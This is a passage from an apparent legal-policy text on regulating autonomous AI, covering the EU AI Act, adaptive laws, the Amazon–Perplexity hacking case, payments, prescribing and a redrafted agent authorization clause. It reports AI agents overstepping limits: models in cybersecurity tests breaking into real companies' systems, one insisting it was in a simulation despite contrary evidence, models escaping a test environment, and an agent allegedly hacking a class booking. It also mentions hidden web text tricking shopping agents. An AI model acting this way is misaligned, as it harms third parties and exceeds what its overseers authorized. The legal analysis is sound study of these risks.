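| Neutral | Applies, but the company may learn what "reasonable care" means only after an accident | Applies to the owner, who cannot inspect the software, and not to the software company, which sends no goods |
| Specific | Applies, and an inspector can check it in a minute | Does not apply, because the robot has no wheels |
| Mixed | Applies, and the agency's test tells the company what to do | Applies once a company registers, with a limit of 3 kilometres an hour until the agency writes a test |

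Another fault of the specific version is that it bans a wheeled robot that detects its surroundings better with cameras alone than others do with a laser. The neutral version treats robots and couriers on foot alike, and it would probably remain usable after these robots are replaced. It suits harms that courts see often enough to develop a standard of care, but it is hard for a roadside inspector to apply.

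The mixed version depends heavily on its last sentence, which sets a default speed. Without it, a slow agency would leave legged robots with no limit, and their makers would gain from every delay. A default of 3 kilometres an hour gives the makers a reason to press the agency for a test. But a default that is too strict becomes an accidental ban, which could last as long as the rule on brake pedals. Because delay is likely, the drafter has to decide who should bear the burden of it.

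### The AI Act's definition and its list of uses

The AI Act is a mixed law on a much larger scale. It defines an AI system functionally, as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament wanted a neutral definition that would fit future systems. National governments and much of the industry preferred a narrower one, limited to machine learning, for legal certainty. The Act adopted the broad version, which also covers systems that reason from rules or knowledge written by people.

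Almost any autonomous system that uses AI fits this definition, but that alone brings few duties. The heavy duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether a recruiter reads the ranking or the software sends out the rejections itself. A personal assistant that buys groceries with its owner's money is not on the list, even if it runs with little supervision. The Act is therefore fairly technology-neutral but quite specific about uses, and a system's autonomy in itself has little effect on which duties apply.

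The Commission can update parts of the Act through secondary laws called delegated acts. These take effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. A new area, a new prohibition or a new definition of AI requires ordinary legislation.

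### The late addition of general-purpose models

The Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, regulated AI by its intended use. That approach does not fit a large language model, which can write poems, screen job applicants or control other software. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy objected to separate tiers of duties for such models, arguing that the Act was meant to regulate applications, not the technology itself.

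The chapter has two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must supply technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication.

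Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). For a model with 100 billion parameters:

- 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold
- 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25, just above it

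The two models would probably have similar abilities, so a developer could avoid the presumption by training on slightly less text. Lawmakers made the threshold less rigid in three ways. A provider whose model is above it may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it or change the threshold by delegated act.

The threshold is a poor guide to autonomy because it counts only the operations used in training. That number stays the same whether a company uses a model to answer exam questions or gives it a browser and a payment card and lets it run errands unsupervised.

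The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, August 2, 2026).

### Whether the specific rules made the Act more durable

A 2025 study in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* examined whether technology neutrality had made the AI Act future-proof. It covered nine policy documents, including the final Act, and assessed the Act's scope, capacity to anticipate risks and enforcement arrangements. Neutrality helped because the broad definition of AI made room for new systems, but it also hurt, because the Act would have been severely outdated without its specific chapter on general-purpose models. The study concluded that departures from neutrality can make a law more future-proof if they widen its reach.

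That conclusion partly follows from how the study measures success. If wider scope counts as future-proofing, any added chapter that covers more systems will improve the score. But a law can cover a future technology and still regulate it badly, as the brake standard did with cars that nobody would brake by foot. The study also could not examine how the law performed in practice. When the study appeared, the Commission could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models, and the high-risk duties still do not apply.

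It is also unclear that the improvement came from naming a technology. Part of the original proposal's weakness was that its duties fell mainly on whoever offered a system for a listed use, not on the developer of the model inside it. Lawmakers could have covered developers of language models without naming the technology, by placing a neutral duty on anyone who supplies software for others to build into high-risk systems. However, that duty would not have covered a model whose main danger lies outside every listed use, such as helping someone make a weapon. The specific chapter did more about that danger than neutral wording about suppliers could have, so the study's argument holds there.

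The study says the European Commission can update the definition of AI by delegated act, which would be an important way to keep it current. But the European Union's amended list of delegated powers doesn't include this power, so the existing wording has to work until new legislation changes it.

Events since the study give its general view some support. The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images, which also covers child sexual abuse material, names a particular abuse because lawmakers wanted an explicit prohibition. A provider breaks the ban if producing such images is the system's purpose, or if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A model's ability to produce the images is not enough by itself. The ban therefore combines a specific harm with a technology-neutral standard of care. The detailed rules under the Act have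 become even more specific. Organizations that certify high-risk systems now apply under a list of codes, some of which name technologies such as expert systems, and the Commission can add codes as the technology changes.

### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the high-risk requirements into technical standards. A provider that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 one standard, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development.

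The European Parliament approved the postponement on June 16, 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
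| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses (originally August 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The delay also widens an exemption. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start may keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. More models can qualify during the extra sixteen months, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

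Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, criticizes the changes for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. This is fair for most of the high-risk requirements, which will be much the same when they take effect, but less fair for machinery. The EU moved AI in machines such as industrial robots out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by August 2028.

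### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that regulators of new technology face. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. EU lawmakers did not ban "nudification" apps in 2024. Two years later the apps were in wide use, but a ban was still practical because few legitimate businesses depended on them. Changing the design of millions of cars is much harder. Drafters should therefore worry most about technologies that people build other things on.

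Neutral wording is one response to the dilemma, because it lets lawmakers address an effect before they know which device will cause it. Another is to legislate now and arrange for somebody to reconsider the rules later. The four common arrangements for doing this differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Arrangement | Model clause | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | The agency shall report on this Part every two years. | The old rule continues |
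| Expiry clause | This permission ends on January 1, 2030. | The rule ends |
| Delegated updating | The agency may change the speed limit in section 3. | The old limit continues |
| Trigger | Section 4 applies once delivery machines have injured 20 people in a year. | A new duty starts |

A review date is easy to add to a rule but also easy to ignore. The Commission must consider every year whether the AI Act's prohibitions and high-risk list need changing, and every four years whether the list needs new areas. A drafter can strengthen a review by requiring the reviewer to publish reasons for leaving the rule unchanged.

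Paul Ohm saw an advantage in technology-specific laws, which is that legislators have to look at them again. An expiry clause gives any law the same advantage, but it favours whoever gains when the law lapses. People restrained by a prohibition can escape it by stalling until it expires, and the governments that let the 1899 balloon ban lapse had by then become more interested in bombing. When a permission expires, the people who hold the power must justify renewing it. It therefore makes sense to put expiry dates on permissions and review dates on prohibitions, unless the prohibition is likely to block a safer machine.

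Delegated updating is faster than legislation, but it moves choices away from elected lawmakers. Under the AI Act, the Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act, and either can revoke the power to adopt such acts at any time. That power has a five-year term but renews automatically unless either institution objects, so the term does little to force a debate.

A trigger brings a new duty into force when a set condition is met, without another vote, though someone must still determine whether the condition has been met. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included a trigger for the high-risk duties. These duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or on a final date if that came sooner. Lawmakers removed the trigger and kept only fixed dates.

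Fixed dates were probably the right choice. People from the regulated companies help to write the standards, so a trigger based on standards would have let an industry postpone its own duties by working slowly, though the final date would have limited the delay. But the fixed dates may arrive before the standards are ready, and the EU would then face the same choice again in 2027.

### Proposals for laws that adapt

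The law professor Thibault Schrepel argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) that lawmakers should stop trying to write rules that last unchanged, because AI develops abilities nobody can predict. He examined eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria of adaptability. About three quarters of the laws require somebody to collect data on their effects, but only one requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large online platforms. Two require machine-readable reports. Under all eight, only the Commission can start a revision.

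He proposes four changes:

- Lawmakers should separate stable principles from technical rules, such as computing thresholds, that officials can change quickly.
- Regulators should receive data continuously, including machine-readable reports of incidents.
- National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups should be able to start a review once a measure passes a set level.
- Regulators in different fields should share what they learn, because a change in data protection law, for example, also affects AI.

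Schrepel's count covers what the laws contain, not how well they work. A law with annual reviews and a diligent regulator may adapt better than one with live data that nobody reads. He is also too harsh on some points. He writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, although Article 7(3) of the Act lets it remove them. He also says full legislative procedures take years, but the 2026 amendments were adopted less than eight months after they were proposed. Much of that speed was due to the approaching deadline, so it may be better evidence for setting fixed dates than for relying on ordinary legislation.

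His third proposal seems the most useful for autonomous systems, because the people who first notice a harmful pattern, such as police officers who keep finding robotaxis in closed lanes, can rarely reopen the rule themselves.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Martin Skladany goes further and recommends writing future rules in advance, using three tools. A trigger brings a rule into force when a condition is met. For example, a ban on training AI with data about human psychological weaknesses could start once models reach a certain benchmark. A sliding scale tightens a rule gradually, such as by restricting access to medical research models as they become more powerful. A decision tree sets out different laws for opposite outcomes. These would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if AI destroys jobs, or improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if it creates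 them.

Skladany expects this approach to let lawmakers act before a problem grows, make them think through several possible futures, and let companies know in advance which rules their progress would trigger. Some AI companies have already voluntarily pledged to adopt certain safeguards if a model gains a dangerous ability. Skladany considers these pledges insufficient because they do not bind every company and carry no penalties.

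The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. Unemployment rises in ordinary recessions, so a trigger based on job losses could start an AI policy for reasons unrelated to AI. If the trigger is a benchmark score, a company that knows the critical score can stop just short of it or avoid taking the test. Skladany responds to worries about rigidity by saying that legislators can always amend an adaptive law. But his case for such laws starts from the premise that legislators put off acting, so a badly chosen trigger would do damage while they delayed amending it.

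A trigger works best when it counts something close to the harm, an independent body does the counting, and the new duty starts by a fixed date even if the trigger hasn't been met. The clause about 20 injuries on the sidewalk meets only the first condition. A better version would have hospitals report the injuries and would start the duty by 2030 at the latest. It should probably also use a rate, since 20 injuries in a million deliveries indicate a much lower risk than 20 in a thousand.

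### Cost, capture and uncertainty

Updating rules costs both regulators and companies money. The European Commission estimated that its 2025 proposal would save companies, public authorities and others between €297 million and €433 million. It also expected its AI Office to need 53 full-time staff for new tasks, mostly supervision, with only 15 coming from existing staff. The live monitoring Schrepel wants would require more staff. Regulators with few staff, such as a city with one transport inspector, should not promise to rewrite their tests every six months.

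Every revision also gives an industry another chance to weaken the law, and frequent small revisions favour companies with the resources to take part in all of them. The 2026 changes to the AI Act suggest that this risk is real, but that a revision can also strengthen a law. The Act had required companies to ensure that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently. The Commission proposed to shift that task to governments, and lawmakers settled on a weaker duty for companies to support their staff's learning. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules, but lawmakers kept the requirement and simplified it. Reopening the law also allowed lawmakers to add a ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images, which the Commission had not proposed.

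Uncertainty is harder to reduce because it comes from the flexibility itself. A company that hurried to meet the August 2026 deadline spent money that its slower competitors could put off spending, and it may hurry less next time. Investors may also hesitate to fund a machine if an agency can change the machine's speed limit at any time. Reviewing the rules on regular dates helps. A city that reconsiders its sidewalk limits every January and gives operators a year to comply will probably cause them less trouble than one that changes its limits rarely but without warning.

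## Applying the method to authorization: access, payments and licences

An AI agent that renews its user's prescription online needs permission to access the pharmacy's website and to spend the user's money, and a licensed person must approve the renewal. All three steps require authorization, meaning permission from a law, an official or an owner to do something otherwise forbidden. American law covers access, payments and licences in separate statutes, which treat the agent differently.

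### "Without authorization" in the hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American law against hacking, forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can enforce it, and so can victims who show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The Act does not define "authorization", so courts have had to decide whose permission counts and how an owner can limit it.

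Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was permitted to use only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not their reasons for entering. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and an employer's rule about proper purposes does not lower it.

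The defendant in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users let Power into their accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' consent was arguably enough at first but not after Facebook's letter. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and is then banned from the bank, so he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users voluntarily shared their passwords.

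Applying the five reading questions to AI agents gives a mixed result. The Act's description of the conduct can fit software because it does not specify how an intruder gains access or depend on a person typing. But the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the access must be intentional. Both requirements are hard to apply when software chooses the target.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

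Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI assistant. If a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. According to the record before the appeals court, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

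According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of covert intrusion and told it to stop immediately. Amazon sued a few days later.

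In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized the access, whatever its customers had permitted. The order applied *Power Ventures* fairly directly.

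The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. It reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges cited a definition of "whoever" from the federal chapter on firearms, but the general definition for federal statutes is nearly the same. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law also failed. The California law defines access more broadly, but the provision Amazon relied on still requires a person who causes the access.

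Even if the assistant is a tool, it could be Perplexity's tool rather than the shopper's, because "whoever" includes companies. The case depended on which machine sent the requests to Amazon. In *Power Ventures* the judges had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook's servers, but Perplexity's servers only processed screenshots and sent back directions. Perplexity might well lose if the same assistant ran its browser in the company's data centre, though the shopper would hardly notice the difference and Amazon would have the same objections. The result therefore depends on the software's inner workings, which is Greenberg's problem of perspective again.

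A better reason for the court's caution was that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people who merely used an AI browser. They also limited the decision to the facts before them, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." At the hearing in June, one of them had said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

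The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If the trial judge finds that those servers did more than the appeals court believed, the August decision may protect Perplexity much less.

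Amazon is also relying more on contract law, an option the Ninth Circuit expressly left open. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate the conditions Amazon's customers have agreed to. Contract claims have succeeded against automated access before. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that the company hiQ had not broken the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles, but hiQ then lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement, and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

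### Whether a user's permission passes to the agent

The Ninth Circuit avoided this question. If the user is the one accessing the site, permission doesn't need to pass to anyone else. The drawback for users is that the assistant's conduct becomes their own. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its customers. Under *Van Buren*, a customer who is allowed to enter the store but uses a forbidden tool there has probably not committed a crime, though Amazon could still claim a breach of contract or close the account.

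Under *Power Ventures*, a user can share only what belongs to the user. A customer can share an order history or a delivery address, but can't authorize access to Amazon's servers. This seems the more accurate description when the agent's provider itself connects to the site. The rule also lets a large platform exclude a competitor's agent for reasons unrelated to security. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) replies that Amazon's store is designed to encourage extra purchases, which an agent sent to buy toilet paper will not make. Both points are fair, and the 1986 law provides no basis for choosing between them.

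Agents can also do things that the user had no authority to permit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person. Most people would have seen that the class was full and joined the waiting list. In terms of the five human tasks, the user had delegated hesitating and refusing along with the booking.

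If an American court applied the Perplexity reasoning to those facts, the user would be the one who accessed the booking system. He had no authorization to change other people's bookings, but he almost certainly did not intend to break in. The agent's provider may not have intended it either, and if the agent ran on the user's computer, the provider did not access the system. The CFAA could then apply to nobody, even though someone lost a place because the agent hacked the system.

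### Intent and the 2026 test incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

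In each test, the prompt told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt also stated that the model had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence |
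| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it realized its mistake |
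| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

The argument that helped Perplexity would not help Anthropic much. The models did not reach the victims' systems through a customer's browser, so on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning Anthropic or its testing partner probably accessed those systems. They plainly had no authorization. Alston & Bird (2026) observe that a person who knowingly broke into another organization in this way would be committing a crime.

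Intent is the difficulty, because Anthropic's staff meant the model to attack a fictional machine and thought it could not reach anything else. Techdirt reports a general view that the company is unlikely to have violated the Act, partly because no human decided to break in.

The incidents differ in intent from the Morris worm of 1988, to which some people have compared them. Anthropic's staff believed they had kept their models away from other people's computers. Robert Morris, a graduate student, designed his worm to enter them, and it spread across the early internet and disabled many machines. He had not meant to cause the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intend the access.

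A prosecutor might try to use the model's state of mind instead. Courts can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, and Opus 4.7 correctly stated in its reasoning that it was attacking a real company. But no established rule attributes software's reasoning in this way, and a court that calls an agent a tool will be reluctant to create one. The evidence would also be hard to interpret. In July Anthropic accepted that its models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

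Its researchers then restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when they added clues that nobody had authorized it. Mythos 5 continued despite increasingly strong hints and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A statute could use this kind of test, which measures how a system responds to signs that it lacks permission, as a functional substitute for intent. Nobody would have to decide what the software believes, but the test would be expensive and a court would need access to the model.

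The intent requirement made sense when it protected people who entered the wrong system by mistake. Breaking into a computer normally took persistence, and people seldom persist by accident. But each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, much of it spent getting past obstacles, so a sustained break-in no longer requires somebody who means to break in.

Civil law may fill part of the gap. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawsuits would most likely rest on negligence, and that further incidents would make such breaches easier to foresee. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a California statute stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove a claim. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility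 of a new British criminal offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm online.

None of these remedies helps a victim who doesn't know about the break-in. When Anthropic first tried to contact the three affected organizations, it reached only two, and neither had detected anything. A duty to report such incidents may therefore be as useful as a new offence.

The wording of the permission also mattered. None of the prompts stated which systems the model could attack. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made this clear.

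### Contracts made by electronic agents

Contract law dealt with software that acts alone much earlier and much more explicitly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every American state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can form a binding contract even if no person knew what they were doing. This is an express extension, and its functional definition, which fitted the ordering systems of the 1990s, still fits an AI shopping assistant.

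The drafters considered AI in their official comment. They assumed that electronic agents would stay within preset programming, but added that future ones might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. They decided that the rule should cover such systems but did not decide what should change when it did.

The Act's rule on mistakes shows the problem. A person who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a shop's electronic agent can cancel if the shop's system gave no chance to correct the error, provided the person reports it promptly and has not benefited from the goods. The drafters were thinking of a human customer and an automated shop. If the customer's own agent makes the same mistake, the rule doesn't apply, and the customer has to rely on the general law of mistake.

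The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting comes from the United Nations commission that developed functional equivalence in the 1990s. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A shop that receives an order for 4,000 umbrellas from a household agent would have trouble enforcing it. An order for two umbrellas instead of one would probably stand, because the shop would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

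That rule works well for obvious mistakes but helps little when an agent consistently makes slightly bad purchases. A model law also binds nobody until a country enacts it.

### Who pays when an agent spends too much

American payment law never named electronic agents. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the regulation under it protect consumers against unauthorized transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost card within two business days of learning of the loss pays at most $50.

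The definition has an exception for anyone to whom the consumer gave the card. If a woman lends her card to her brother for groceries and he buys a television, the bank does not have to refund her unless she had already told the bank that he could no longer use the card. She chose to trust him, and the bank could not know that she had lent him the card only for groceries.

This rule fits AI agents badly. If the agent is a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer, not another person. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, that company had the card because the consumer provided it. In both cases the consumer probably bears the loss.

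Suppose the same woman asks an agent to buy one pair of running shoes for less than $100 and lets it use her debit card. The likely results under American law are as follows.

| What happens | Is she bound by the sale? | Must the bank refund her? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys one pair for $90 | Yes | No |
| The agent buys ten pairs for $900 | Probably, unless the law of mistake releases her | Probably not |
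| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent buy a gift card for a thief | Possibly, if the shop is innocent | Unclear, but she may well lose |
| A thief steals her card number from the agent's provider and uses it | No | Yes, if she reports it in time |

The third case is plausible. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recounts a warning from the law professor Christoph Busch that malicious instructions in web pages could trick agents into purchases their users never wanted. For the user, losing money because a thief deceived the agent is much like losing it because a thief stole the card. The legal difference comes from a definition based on who started the payment.

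The exception for a borrowed card made sense because people lend cards rarely, to people they know, and can ask for them back. An agent may keep a card for years, and switching off shopping in its settings does not notify the bank. Because the exception's wording also covers agents, consumers bear a risk that nobody decided they should carry. A drafter could fix much of this problem by treating a payment outside the user's recorded instructions as unauthorized and letting the bank recover the money from the agent's provider.

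### Licences to prescribe

The federal rule on prescription drugs cannot be read as silently covering AI, because it specifies who may prescribe. It requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law" to administer the drug, and states license people. Software that writes prescriptions on its own therefore fails the first reading question, however good it is.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would change this with something close to a deeming clause. AI could "qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs" only if both the state authorized it and the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved, cleared or authorized the technology.

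The bill would give software a doctor's power to prescribe but few of the restraints on that power. A prescribing doctor identifies the patient, may hesitate over a strange request, can refuse a drug to someone who is misusing it, and sees a limited number of people a day. Patients can sue a careless doctor, and a licensing board can end the doctor's career. The bill makes software eligible to prescribe without making anyone answerable for its mistakes. The 2022 amendment to the road traffic convention left a similar gap. A state could add the missing duties when it authorizes the software, but the bill doesn't require it to.

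Utah took a narrower route in January 2026, when it announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions without a doctor's approval each time. State law lets Utah's AI policy office relax rules temporarily for such experiments. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Because the system only renews prescriptions, a human has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. The system refers uncertain cases to a doctor, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for the system's decisions.

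Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system acted alone. This review would probably catch common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If the system makes one serious mistake in a thousand renewals, the chance that doctors see none in the first 250 is 0.999^250, or about 78 percent. At the same rate, 100,000 renewals would contain about 100 serious mistakes. A drafter who copied the pilot should add random checks for as long as the system prescribes.

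Utah's permission still compares well with the federal bill. It specifies the company, the task and the drugs, and errors are insured. It also fits the proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2026). They would use a "traffic light" system to set an AI agent's freedom according to the risk of the task, together with a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Renewing a blood pressure drug might be green or amber, while a first prescription for an opioid would be a good candidate for the list.

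### A redrafted permission

Imagine an older rule on online accounts that reads:

> An account holder may authorize another person to use the account.

Its drafter was thinking of a spouse or an assistant. A court could hold that an AI agent is not a person and falls outside the rule, or that the user has authorized the company behind it. On the second reading, the rule gives that company a power with no stated limits. The same sentence could be redrafted as follows:

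> (1) An account holder may authorize a software agent to use the account. A site may refuse agents only under a published rule that applies equally to all agents, including its own. (2) The authorization must be in a record that states the tasks, the sites and a spending limit. The agent must identify itself to each site. It may not bypass a password, a block or a limit on places or quantities. (3) The authorization ends when the task is complete, when the account holder withdraws it, or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The provider must then stop the agent and notify any bank whose card it holds. (4) The provider must compensate the account holder and anyone else for loss that the agent causes by acting outside the authorization, whether or not the provider intended or expected it. If no company provides the agent, the person who installed it counts as the provider.

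The first paragraph keeps the two permissions required by *Power Ventures* but limits the second. Amazon could exclude every shopping agent from its store, but it could not exclude Perplexity's while admitting its own. Some sites would reasonably object that they trust their own software more than another company's. A drafter who agrees could let sites set a security test that is open to any agent.

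The second paragraph supplies what Anthropic's prompts lacked. Permission for "any lawful use", a phrase from military AI contracts, would leave the agent to work out its own limits. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act of 2026, similarly calls for documented, limited and revocable authorization from the user and for records of what the agent does. Records alone may not be enough. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and incentives may fail with agents that work at unprecedented speed and make decisions people cannot interpret. A spending limit enforced by the bank works even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

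Thirty days is arbitrary. Permission for a weekly grocery order would need to last longer, perhaps a year, while permission to buy a single pair of shoes needs to last only a day. An expiry date is worthwhile because people forget which agents can use their cards, and a forgotten permission otherwise lasts until something goes wrong.

With these clauses in place, the woman who wanted one pair of shoes could recover the $900 from the agent's provider, because ten pairs exceeded her limit. The person who lost a place in the fitness class could also claim against the provider, without proving that anyone meant to hack the booking system. If hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into buying a gift card, the provider would pay first and could then pursue the thief. The provider is also best placed to make its agent harder to trick.

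The user would still be responsible for some errors. If she told the agent to spend up to $1,000 on shoes and it bought ten pairs she disliked, it acted within the authorization, and she would have to return them as any other buyer would. Providers would probably respond to strict liability by charging more or refusing risky tasks. The last sentence of the fourth paragraph is harsher, since a hobbyist who installs a free agent at home would carry the same liability as a large company. A drafter might cap the hobbyist's liability or require insurance, but without that sentence a company could escape the rule by publishing its agent for users to install themselves.

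## United States military rules on autonomous weapons

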